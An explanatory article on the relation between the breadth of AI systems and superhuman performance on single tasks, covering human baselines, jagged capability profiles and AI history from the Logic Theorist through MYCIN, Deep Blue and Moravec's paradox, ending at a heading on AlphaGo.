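# How broad AI capability relates to superhuman performance on tasks

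## What breadth, performance and "superhuman" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of work they can do and how well they do each kind. Discussions of AI often confuse the two. For example, a program that beats the world champion at chess sounds cleverer than any schoolchild, although it may be unable to do anything else. A chatbot also sounds close to human because it will attempt any question, even though a trained person may do much of the same work better. Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about how the two properties are connected.

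A task is a piece of work with some standard of success, such as multiplying two numbers, translating a letter or finding a tumour on a scan. A system's performance level is how well it does one task compared with a named group of people. Its breadth, or generality, is how many different kinds of task it can do at a stated level. A pocket calculator can do countless sums, but it has little breadth because they are all arithmetic.

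Breadth is harder to define than performance because the boundaries between kinds of task are partly a matter of convention. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade it in five levels, the highest being a system that can do the whole range of human cognitive work. The online essay *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* also treats generality as a matter of degree, though it acknowledges that nobody has a mature formal theory of it. It proposes looking at how much a system can learn instead of how much it knows. Counting present skills leaves out this ability to learn. For example, someone who has never studied law may still be able to learn it. The two approaches are closer if learning an unfamiliar task is itself counted as a task.

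### Four cases on two scales

A calculator has very high performance at arithmetic but almost no breadth. It instantly computes 317 × 913 = 289,421, a multiplication that *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) uses as an example of something most people cannot do in their heads.

A chess engine, a program built only to play chess, is superhuman at that one task. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) notes that engines passed the best human players decades ago. Chess strength is measured by Elo rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts results, so a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect about 91% of the points. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), the engine Stockfish was rated 3652 on a list for computer programs in April 2026, and Leela Chess Zero was rated 3444. An engine's strength at chess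 does not carry over to other tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, could not play checkers.

An ordinary adult loses to each machine at its own task but can do thousands of things that neither machine can, such as cook a meal, argue with a landlord, read a map, or learn a new card game from a friend's explanation. The adult does most of these things passably and may be very good at one or two, usually the ones they do for a living.

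The fourth case is a current language model. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted on examples rather than from written rules. It learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and further training teaches it to answer questions and carry out instructions. Its breadth is obvious to anyone who has used one, and some of its results are far beyond what ordinary people can do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists recent feats of AI models, including a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and the rewriting of a 500,000-line software project in another programming language in under two weeks.

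By contrast, Sol, a leading general-purpose model, plays chess only at a level that many keen amateurs reach. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) tested language models against eight engines of graded strength. The paper's own model, which was specially trained in chess, reached 2697 on the scale of the online chess site Lichess. Sol finished more than 600 points below it, at under 2100, and Gemini more than 450 points below it. Even the chess-trained model was weaker than the chess engine Leela.

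The calculator and the engine have very high performance but hardly any breadth, while the adult has great breadth and mostly modest performance. The language model is hard to plot because it has no single performance level. Describing it takes a capability profile, a list of performance levels for each task or ability. The lowest level in a profile is its floor and the highest is its peak. For example, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) reports that memory for facts, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities across the AI systems it covers, and that planning actions and keeping track of objects that have gone out of sight were among the weakest.

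That ordering would be odd in a person, since infants learn early that a hidden toy still exists and take much longer to learn to talk. A profile like this is called jagged because its strengths and weaknesses fall in very different places from those of people. Unevenness alone doesn't make a profile jagged, since people are uneven too. Some writers also use the word for differences between similar prompts. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) uses it for a model that answers one prompt correctly and then gets a similar-looking prompt confidently wrong, which makes it hard for a user to know when to trust the model.

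Individual weak spots can disappear quickly. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269. A commenter who tried the same task on OpenAI's o3 reported that it succeeded. The example is dated, but the broader argument, that people and AI systems can't be sensibly ranked on a single scale, doesn't depend on which tasks AI systems currently do badly.

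### Better than whom?

Strictly, "superhuman" means better than every human at the task. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition for the highest of its levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI). More loosely, the word may mean only that a system has beaten most experts, the average expert, or some people researchers paid to take a test. Each of these can be a substantial achievement, but they are different, so anyone who claims superhuman performance should say which they mean.

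The human baseline is the group of people to whom researchers compare a system. It might be typical adults, trained professionals or the best person alive. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and would score a system by the percentage of that sample it outperforms. This is a sensible way to test whether a system matches ordinary educated people, but it cannot establish that a system is superhuman, because the sample is very unlikely to include the best person in the world at a given task. The paper advises further scrutiny even of a system that reaches the 99th percentile on everything.

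The effect of the choice of human baseline is easiest to see on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. Its leaderboard gives humans 100%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that this means at least two people, out of the nine or ten who typically tried each puzzle, solved at least part of it. The average participant solved about 53% or less of the set on which AI systems compete. Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%, which is far above the average participant's score but below the leaderboard's human score, which pools the results of several people.

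The successor, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small game-like environments that come without instructions. Its makers describe it as 100% solvable by humans, which again means that at least two people beat each environment, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Across the 25 public environments, people from the general public found complete solutions in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. ARC Prize also changed the baseline for efficiency from the second-best player on each level to the median player. This raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but it substantially changed what a perfect score means.

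Some rankings have no human baseline. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates current general models, including Gemini 4, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, at ten games. The weakest model in each game gets a rating of zero. One version of Gemini 4 leads at chess with 1648, but this rating only measures its strength relative to other language models, so it can't be used to compare the model with human players.

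Even after the comparison group is chosen, the test conditions can determine whether a model outperforms it. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people and 20 AI models that take in both images and text on 960 questions about pictures. When people saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, they got 66.9% right, and 13 of the 20 models beat them. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0% right, and only 6 of the same models did better on the same questions. Most published tests do not give enough detail for a reader to notice such a difference. Of 101 reports introducing benchmarks of this type, 52 gave no human score, and only one mentioned a time limit for the people it tested.

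"Human-level" has another ambiguity, probably the most important one for judging broad systems. Nobody is an expert at most tasks. A good radiologist, for example, is usually an amateur at contract law, Portuguese and plumbing. A system at "human level" on everything might therefore match one person, who is very good at one or two things and middling at many others, or it might match the relevant specialist at every task, which no human has ever done.

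Language models fall between the two. Specialists average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) covers leading models that score 85 to 88%, though these scores don't show how the models compare with the best specialists. A model that can also write software and translate between dozens of languages covers more subjects than any single person, but it can still lose to a specialist in any one of them. It is ahead of typical adults and behind some professionals, so whether it is called superhuman depends on the comparison group.

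Definitions of more advanced AI should specify the human baseline. Genewein and colleagues use AGI for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence for one that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. As a yardstick for superintelligence, they suggest tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They specify the year because people can do more with better tools, so a baseline without a date would rise as technology improves and eventually include humans who use AI.

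*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" cannot serve as a theoretical definition, because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that the term has no definite reference point. That seems right for a mathematical definition, but in practical comparisons these differences are mostly a reason to specify the group of people, the date and the tools available.

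### Two systems with the same average

An invented example shows how these choices interact. Two systems attempt five tasks, and each number is the percentage of adults the system outperforms on that task.

| Task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a letter | 60 | 99 |
| Reading a chest X-ray | 60 | 99 |
| Summarising a contract | 60 | 82 |
| Planning a delivery round | 60 | 10 |
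| Following a ball under moving cups | 60 | 10 |
| Average | 60 | 60 |
| Floor | 60 | 10 |
| Peak | 60 | 99 |

Whether A or B is more general depends on the level of performance that counts as being able to do a task. If that level is the 50th percentile, A can do five tasks and B can do three. At the 80th percentile, A can do none and B can still do three. At the 10th, they tie. A definition of breadth therefore has to state the level it uses.

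The averages cannot settle it either, because A and B have the same average despite their different profiles. On a plot of the share of tasks a system can do against the percentile required, A's line stays at 100% up to the 60th percentile and then drops to zero. B's line falls to 60% after the 10th percentile, to 40% after the 82nd and to zero after the 99th. The area under each line equals that system's average, which is 60 for both (for B, 10 + (0.6 × 72) + (0.4 × 17) = 60). The Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence that inspired Genewein and colleagues, has the same weakness. It is an average over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones, so two very different profiles could in principle receive the same score. A jaggedness index, which measures the unevenness itself, has to be reported next to the average.

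For some uses, a system's weakest task matters most. If a job requires all five tasks in sequence, B will keep failing at the delivery round, however good its translations are. But if the user can give the first three tasks to B and the other two to a person, B is by far the better choice.

B's 99th-percentile scores on translation and X-rays are weaker evidence that it is close to superhuman than they seem, because the comparison is with all adults. One adult in a hundred, or tens of millions of people, still does at least as well. Far fewer than one adult in a hundred is a doctor, so a system could reach the 99th percentile at reading X-rays and still be worse at it than every radiologist. Compared with specialists, B might be quite ordinary even at its best tasks.

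To be superhuman at everything, a system can't lag on any task. A has 40 points to make up on each of its five tasks, while B has very little to make up on two and 90 points on two others. A's lowest score is higher, but A isn't necessarily closer, because percentile points don't measure difficulty. The last few points at the top of a skilled trade may take more work than all the ones before. The table also doesn't show whether progress on one task helps with the others. If it does, A's broad competence might be most of what a system needs to become expert, or B's two strong skills might help it improve on the weak ones. If it doesn't, each task will need separate work.

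## 1956 to 1980: intelligence understood as logic

The founders of AI research expected skill at one kind of task to carry over to nearly all others, and they started with logical reasoning. Most people find it hard to prove theorems and regard those who can as clever. A proof also consists of explicit steps, which suits a machine. Their approach, symbolic AI, used programs that reason by applying explicit rules to symbols that stand for things and ideas.

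### How the first programs searched

The Logic Theorist, a 1956 program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, searched for proofs in elementary logic. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) reports a test of the program on the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. The program proved 38 of them. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes.

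Theorem 2.12 is a good example. It states that p implies not-not-p: if it is raining, then it is false that it is not raining. The program could use the axioms and any theorem it had already proved. It could replace a letter with another expression, as long as it did so throughout, and it could swap an expression for its definition. *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q". A short proof runs as follows:

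1. Start from an earlier theorem: p or not-p.
2. Put not-p in place of p throughout: not-p or not-not-p.
3. Rewrite this using the definition: p implies not-not-p.

Most of the work in proving a theorem is finding where to start. The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem it was trying to prove. It searched its stored theorems for one with a similar form, and if none fitted, it looked for a simpler problem whose solution would also solve the original one.

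With all the earlier theorems in memory, the program proved 2.12 in about ten seconds. When the researchers removed them, it failed. When they restored only 2.03 (if p implies not-q, then q implies not-p), it found a longer proof in fifteen minutes. Putting not-p for p and p for q turns 2.03 into "if not-p implies not-p, then p implies not-not-p". Proving that not-p implies itself then completes the proof of 2.12.

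The Logic Theorist relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but guarantee nothing. Newell and his co-authors estimated that their main exhaustive method would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the program proved in minutes. They took its success as evidence that people solve problems in a similar way. That evidence was weaker than it seemed, because a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without any heuristics, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus points out in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

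Still, the Logic Theorist found one proof more elegant than Russell and Whitehead's, according to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*. Its makers listed the program as a co-author of an article, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* declined to publish.

The same team designed its next program, the General Problem Solver, for breadth by separating the method of solving problems from the subject matter. The program compared its current situation with its goal, picked out a difference and looked for an action that reduces differences of that kind. If something prevented the action, removing the obstacle became the next goal. The team's everyday example was a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car needs a battery. The staff at a repair shop have batteries but don't know that the parent needs one, so the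 parent telephones. The program used this method, called means-ends analysis, to solve puzzles such as getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river without the cannibals eating the missionaries.

The nursery example makes the method look more general than it was, because whoever wrote it had already decided that the battery mattered and the colour of the car didn't.

### From logic to general intelligence

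In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) later stated the theory behind this work as the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system combines symbols, which are physical patterns, into larger structures called expressions. It also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Some expressions designate processes, which the system can carry out. A general-purpose computer running a suitable program fits this description.

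According to the hypothesis, a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any such system, if it is large enough, can be organised to show general intelligence. Newell and Simon used "general intelligence" to mean roughly the range of human action, within some limits of speed and complexity.

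Early optimism about AI depended on a further inference, which nobody set out in quite this form:

1. Thinking is the manipulation of symbols according to rules.
2. A computer can carry out any manipulation of symbols for which someone can write the rules.
3. Computers already do this well in logic, which people find difficult.
4. Programs of the same kind will therefore soon do everything else that people do by thinking.

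The makers of the Logic Theorist introduced it as a way to learn how to solve difficult problems, such as proving theorems, discovering scientific laws, playing chess and understanding English prose. Dreyfus objected that these are very different activities, and that success at proving theorems is little evidence of an ability to understand prose.

The objection is good because the conclusion doesn't follow even if the first three steps are true. They imply at most that a suitable program exists, and don't show how hard it would be to write or how long it would take to run. The third step also assumes that what is hard for people is hard for machines. Logical skill is a fair sign of general competence in people, because someone who can prove theorems can nearly always follow a story and recognise a face as well, but the Logic Theorist could prove theorems without being able to do either.

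Newell and Simon were more careful in 1975 than this inference suggests. They compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, as a broad claim that evidence could overturn. They conceded that few programs worked at expert level, naming one for checkers and one for chemistry. Programs played chess like competent amateurs and were far worse than people at seeing, understanding speech or moving around. Newell and Simon also argued that nobody had a competing theory specified in comparable detail, but that could change as soon as someone built a different kind of system.

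### Simon's predictions

Simon's public forecasts were bolder. In a 1957 lecture written with Newell, he said that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that the range of problems they could handle would match the range of the human mind "in a visible future" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). He also set deadlines, and set more in 1960, as Langlois (2002) describes in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*.

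| Made in | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Missed; Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| 1957 | A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | Missed; AI systems were proving famous conjectures in 2026 |
| 1957 | Most theories in psychology will be programs or statements about programs | 1967 | Partly right; by 1975 such theories were prominent in research on problem solving and memory |
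| 1960 | Machines will duplicate the brain's problem-solving abilities | 1970 | Missed |
| 1960 | Machines will be able to perform every human function in organisations | Well before 1985 | Missed |
| 1965 | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | Missed |

The origin of the last prediction is uncertain. AGIRecord, a website that tracks forecasts, dates it to 1965 and attributes it to Simon's book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. *This week in The History of AI* attributes it to the 1960 book *The New Science of Management Decision*. If the 1960 date is right, the deadline was 1980, and the prediction had not come true by then either.

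Some of Simon's contemporaries thought the theorem prediction was already coming true. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised a geometry program for a new proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, around AD 300. In 1960, a ten-year-old novice beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program in 35 moves. According to Langlois, Simon still maintained in 1994 that all his predictions except the one about chess had come true. That claim is hard to accept for his predictions about human work.

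Simon foresaw something like a jagged profile, with machines advancing faster in reasoning than in perception and movement. In 1960 he thought that replacing human eyes, hands and legs was much further off than replacing human problem solving, though he wrongly believed that reasoning as a whole was nearly solved. He also distinguished what machines would be able to do from what employers would use them for. He expected that if computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but only a hundred times faster than stenographers, a smaller share of employees would be bookkeepers and a larger share would be stenographers.

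### Combinatorial explosion

One reason it wasn't nearly solved is that the number of possibilities in a search grows exponentially with the number of steps. If a program has B choices at every step and a solution takes D steps, there are B^D sequences to consider. With four choices and 20 steps, that is about 1.1 trillion sequences. This growth is called combinatorial explosion.

Heuristics reduce the number of choices. If they cut four choices to two at each step, the same 20 steps produce only about a million sequences, but 40 steps again produce 1.1 trillion. Newell and Simon acknowledged that selective search usually postpones the explosion without preventing it. The explosion had already affected the Logic Theorist, whose running time rose sharply with each extra step in a proof.

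When Newell and George Ernst retired the General Problem Solver in 1967, they explained that the program took up much of the computer's memory and quickly filled the rest with new data. They added that more memory would not have removed its conceptual difficulties.

In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill made combinatorial explosion central to a critical review of AI for the Science Research Council, which funded British research. Lighthill was fairly positive about practical automation and computer models of the brain, but much more critical of the work on general-purpose robots and problem solvers that was meant to connect the two. In his view, researchers had demonstrated their methods on small puzzles and had not dealt with how fast the possibilities multiply in realistic ones. He attributed the success of some programs mostly to detailed knowledge of one subject that people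 had built into them. Britain then cut its support for AI research at most universities.

Lighthill was right that success on a small problem was poor evidence of success on a large one. This is a strong argument against general search methods, but it doesn't rule out a program that can identify which possibilities to ignore. Newell and Simon noted that chess grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred branches, while some programs examined a million. They thought a master might need to recognise around 50,000 patterns, and that a program could likewise replace some of its search with recognition. In 1975 researchers had very little experience of building such programs.

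### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Other critics argued that machines had permanent limits. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas published the best-known argument of this kind in 1961, and the mathematician Roger Penrose developed it further in books of 1989 and 1994. It starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for deriving theorems mechanically. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The argument runs as follows:

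1. Suppose that a machine matches a human mathematician. Everything it can prove is then a theorem of some formal system, F.
2. If F is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, Gödel's method produces a sentence, G, which amounts to "F does not prove G".
3. F cannot prove G. But that is exactly what G states, so G is true.
4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, although the machine cannot prove it.
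5. The same reasoning applies to any machine, so no machine matches the mathematician.

The standard reply is that step 4 assumes too much, because the reasoning only establishes that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and a typical system F can prove that conditional statement itself. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. This may be easy for a simple system. But if F captures all of the mathematician's own reasoning, it would be enormously complicated, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The mathematician would need to know that their own reasoning never leads to a contradiction. Gottlob Frege, an able logician, believed his system was consistent until Russell found a contradiction in it.

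Penrose's version restricts F to methods that mathematicians can see are sound. Critics reply that people might be machines that could not recognise their rules as their own, or could not verify them. People also face limits of the same type. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which everyone except Lucas can consistently accept.

The reply seems decisive against the claim that Gödel's theorem proves people superior to machines, though it doesn't prove that people are machines. The Gödel argument has little bearing on how well a system performs, because a machine could outdo every mathematician at proving theorems and still have a Gödel sentence. The argument includes no example of an open problem in mathematics that a machine would fail to solve, so the AI proofs of 2026 don't refute it.

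### Dreyfus's four areas

Dreyfus's argument did concern particular tasks. He sorted intelligent activity into four areas:

- Area I consists of simple associations, such as memorising nonsense syllables or looking up words in a dictionary.
- Area II consists of simple formal problems, such as elementary logic and noughts and crosses, where the rules are exact and a computer can work everything out.
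- Area III consists of complex formal problems, such as chess and Go. The rules are exact, but there are too many possibilities to check them all.
- Area IV consists of activities that are orderly without following definite rules, such as understanding everyday language, solving riddles and recognising a typical example of something.

He held that computers could handle the first two areas and part of the third, but not the fourth. His main reason was that meaning depends on context. A knife means one thing in a kitchen, another in an operating theatre and another in a fight. A program has to recognise the context from certain features, but which features matter depends on a wider context, which it also has to recognise, and so on. He argued that people avoid this regress because they are always already in a situation, which their bodies and needs make meaningful. He regarded the fourth area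 as more basic than logic, since children learn to speak before they learn mathematics.

There was good evidence for this at the time. US government agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation, and in 1966 the National Academy of Sciences published a report that found no prospect of useful results. Dreyfus was also right that everyday abilities might be harder to program than those people associate with high intelligence.

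His conclusion was about digital computers, and he allowed that an artificial being with a sufficiently human-like body might be intelligent. He argued that a fully formed adult intelligence could not be programmed, but left open whether a computer could start like a child and learn to become intelligent, though he saw little reason to expect it. Language models, which run on digital computers and have no bodies, now handle a great deal of everyday language. This is strong evidence against his view that such abilities depend on a human body and human needs, but weaker evidence against his narrower claim that nobody could write them down as rules.

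Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had replied to Dreyfus's earlier papers in a scathing memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He accused Dreyfus of repeatedly treating the failure of one algorithm as proof that a problem was unsolvable. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could only find an item in a long list by checking every entry. Papert also objected to yes-or-no questions such as whether computers can play chess, and thought one should ask how well they play and on how large a computer. He complained that Dreyfus's theory "takes account of no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'", when a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity of existing ones might manage a task they were too small for.

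These are sound objections to any claim of impossibility, and capacity did turn out to matter a great deal. They don't show that the programs of 1968 were on the right track. Papert insisted that progress was steady, but Dreyfus's pessimism about everyday language proved more accurate for several decades.

### What Dreyfus said about chess

In *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, Martin and Williams (2025) checked the record and found that Dreyfus never made two claims often attributed to him: that no computer would ever play good chess, and that none would even beat a ten-year-old. The second story comes from his accurate report that a ten-year-old had beaten one particular program in 1960. Dreyfus himself lost to MIT's chess program MacHack in 1967.

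In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, including chess. But he also listed chess among "uncomputable games", because in practice no computer could check every line of play. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had estimated that there were at least 10^120 possible games. In 1972 Dreyfus said that how far heuristics could go was an empirical question, but added that MacHack's apparent lack of progress was just what one would expect from the limitations of digital computers. He never declared championship chess impossible, but he was considerably more pessimistic about it than he later suggested.

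Martin and Williams argue that Dreyfus overlooked the possibility that a program could use records of what experts did, without anyone having to explain why they did it. Deep Blue, for instance, drew on 700,000 stored games. Dreyfus had considered checking every line of play and using heuristics based on rules that experts could state, but he thought that experts could not put their skill into rules. He also knew that some games have a mathematical shortcut. In nim, where players take turns removing matchsticks from rows, a simple calculation gives the winning move. Chess has no known shortcut of this kind.

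Martin and Williams see the same approach in language models, which learn from text people have written. On this view, Dreyfus could have been right that expertise can't be reduced to stated rules but wrong about what computers could do with it. However, Deep Blue looked up positions that had occurred before, while a language model can respond to sentences nobody has written. Language models are therefore the more serious challenge to Dreyfus, because coping with new situations is much of what he thought computers couldn't do.

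Martin and Williams also tested ChatGPT on formal proofs and found that deductive logic was not one of its strengths. Simon and Dreyfus would both have expected the opposite, since each thought logic was the easy part for a computer.

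## 1970 to 2017: programs that beat experts at a single task

Lighthill had noticed that the AI programs that worked usually contained a lot of knowledge about one subject. In the 1970s many researchers adopted this approach, setting aside general problem solving to build expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists in a narrow field.

### MYCIN

MYCIN, which a team at Stanford University began in the early 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Its knowledge consisted of several hundred if–then rules. One of them, Rule 27, appears in a lecture from MIT and amounts to this:

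- If a standard laboratory stain shows that the bacterium is gram-negative,
- and it is rod-shaped,
- and it grows without oxygen,
- then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*.

The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a measure of the strength of the evidence, where 1 means certainty. If the doctor was only 0.8 sure of the shape and certain of the rest, MYCIN multiplied 0.7 by 0.8 to get 0.56. If a second rule pointed to the same bacterium with a strength of 0.4, MYCIN then added 40% of the difference between 0.56 and 1, which raised the total to about 0.74.

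Like the Logic Theorist, MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify a bacterium, it searched for rules that ended in an identification, then tried to establish whether their conditions held, using other rules where it could. If no rule applied, it prompted the doctor for the answer. UT Austin's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* sets out this procedure in a few lines of code.

An early test of MYCIN on blood infections was hard to interpret because the assessors disagreed about the right treatment and might have been biased for or against a computer. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore ran a blinded comparison, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same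 written summaries. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged these prescriptions and the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a program.

| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings, out of 80 | Cases a majority found acceptable, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 | 5 |
| Average of the five specialists | 44.4 | 4.4 |
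| Treatment actually given | 46 | 7 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist, and on the majority count it tied with the doctors who had treated the patients. Those doctors tended to prescribe several broad antibiotics where one or none would have been enough. This ten-patient test is good evidence that MYCIN matched specialists at choosing drugs for meningitis, but it is too small to show that MYCIN was better than all of them.

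The test also left out much of a doctor's work, because somebody else had already examined the patients and written down what mattered. In 1984 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, showed how little MYCIN's rules covered. He described a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, and the program recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. It had no rules about dehydration or about what a patient is. The drug would probably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would have died of dehydration first.

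### Chess and Hofstadter's prediction

One could think of MYCIN as a very well-organised textbook. Chess seemed to demand more, because strong players appear to rely on imagination and judgement. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a popular book about minds and mathematics, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program that only played chess would never beat every human player. He suggested that a program that good would have general intelligence and moods, and might respond to an invitation to play by saying, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

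In May 1997, thirty years after the deadline Simon had set, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. No human baseline could have been more demanding, but six games is a short match, and Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before. Chess programs have since improved so much that nobody disputes that they play better than the best humans.

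Deep Blue searched through possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those and so on. It scored the position at the end of each line using about 8,000 features, such as the pieces left on the board, the safety of the king and the arrangement of the pawns. It then worked back from these scores to choose a move, assuming that each side would play its best move. Its designers had chosen the features and adjusted their weights with the help of grandmasters.

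In a typical three-minute search, Deep Blue looked about 12 half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player), and much further in forcing sequences. A chess position has around 35 legal moves, so 12 half-moves give 35^12 sequences, or about 3.4 × 10^18. At 200 million positions a second, roughly the machine's top speed, checking them all would take more than 500 years. A method called alpha-beta pruning makes the search feasible by skipping sequences that cannot affect the choice of move. For example, if one reply to a move wins the queen, the program can skip the other replies because the move is already worse than the alternatives. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, the number of final positions falls to about 2 × 35^6, or 3.7 billion, which takes around 18 seconds to check. The number of positions still grew exponentially with depth, but fast hardware and pruning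 let Deep Blue search deeply enough to beat the champion.

None of this gave Deep Blue any other ability. After the 1996 match, the computer scientist Ernest Davis listed some of the things the program could not do in his *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, such as explain what checkmate is or work out whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Any beginner can do both. Davis still thought that Hofstadter had been right about something deeper. In his view, Kasparov won in 1996 because he could step back from the game and work out where the program was weak. That was not enough in the 1997 rematch, which Kasparov lost.

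Hofstadter changed his view of chess but not of intelligence. He said in February 1996, in remarks printed by The Spokesman-Review, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." In a 2013 profile, excerpted by Longreads as *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he granted that Deep Blue played very good chess but asked "so what?", since it revealed nothing about how Kasparov understands a chessboard. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov recalled that AI researchers were similarly disappointed. They had hoped for a machine that played with human creativity and intuition, but got one that won by calculation.

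This can look like changing the standard for thought once a machine has met it. The Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott argued in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that saying Deep Blue doesn't think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't fly because it doesn't flap its wings. But whether Deep Blue was thinking matters little for the relation between performance and breadth. Hofstadter's prediction depended on inferring that anything that does a task must do it the way people do. People may well need general abilities to play championship chess, since they can examine only a few positions a second at best, but a machine that examines 200 million a second doesn't need the same abilities. The difficulty of a task for people is therefore poor evidence that a machine must be broad to do it.

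### Moravec's paradox

Before Deep Blue won, the roboticist Hans Moravec had proposed a more general pattern. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Simon had expected a similar pattern in 1960.

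Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built elaborate machinery for both into the brain. People don't notice this machinery, so seeing feels effortless. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it. A computer can therefore match human reasoning with a fairly simple program, but to match human vision it has to equal the machinery that evolution built.

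The explanation fits chess and walking, but it fits language less well. Human language is very young by evolutionary standards, yet for decades it was about as hard for programs as vision. Reasoning, too, was easy to automate only when it had exact rules and a small set of relevant facts. For example, neither the Logic Theorist nor MYCIN could have advised someone on whether to sue a landlord.

More recently, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has objected that nobody tested the pattern on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers tend to ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, because they are boring, and tasks that are hard for both, because they seem hopeless. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each of the four combinations of easy and hard. Across all 100, difficulty for people does not predict difficulty for machines. But if researchers discuss only the 50 tasks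 that are easy for one and hard for the other, every task that is hard for people will be easy for machines, and vice versa.

This is a strong objection to treating the paradox as a law, or using it to forecast which abilities machines will acquire next. But Moravec was right about the machines of 1988, which played good checkers but couldn't cross a cluttered room. His observation is still a good counterexample to the old assumption that a machine capable of hard tasks would easily manage the rest.

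### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

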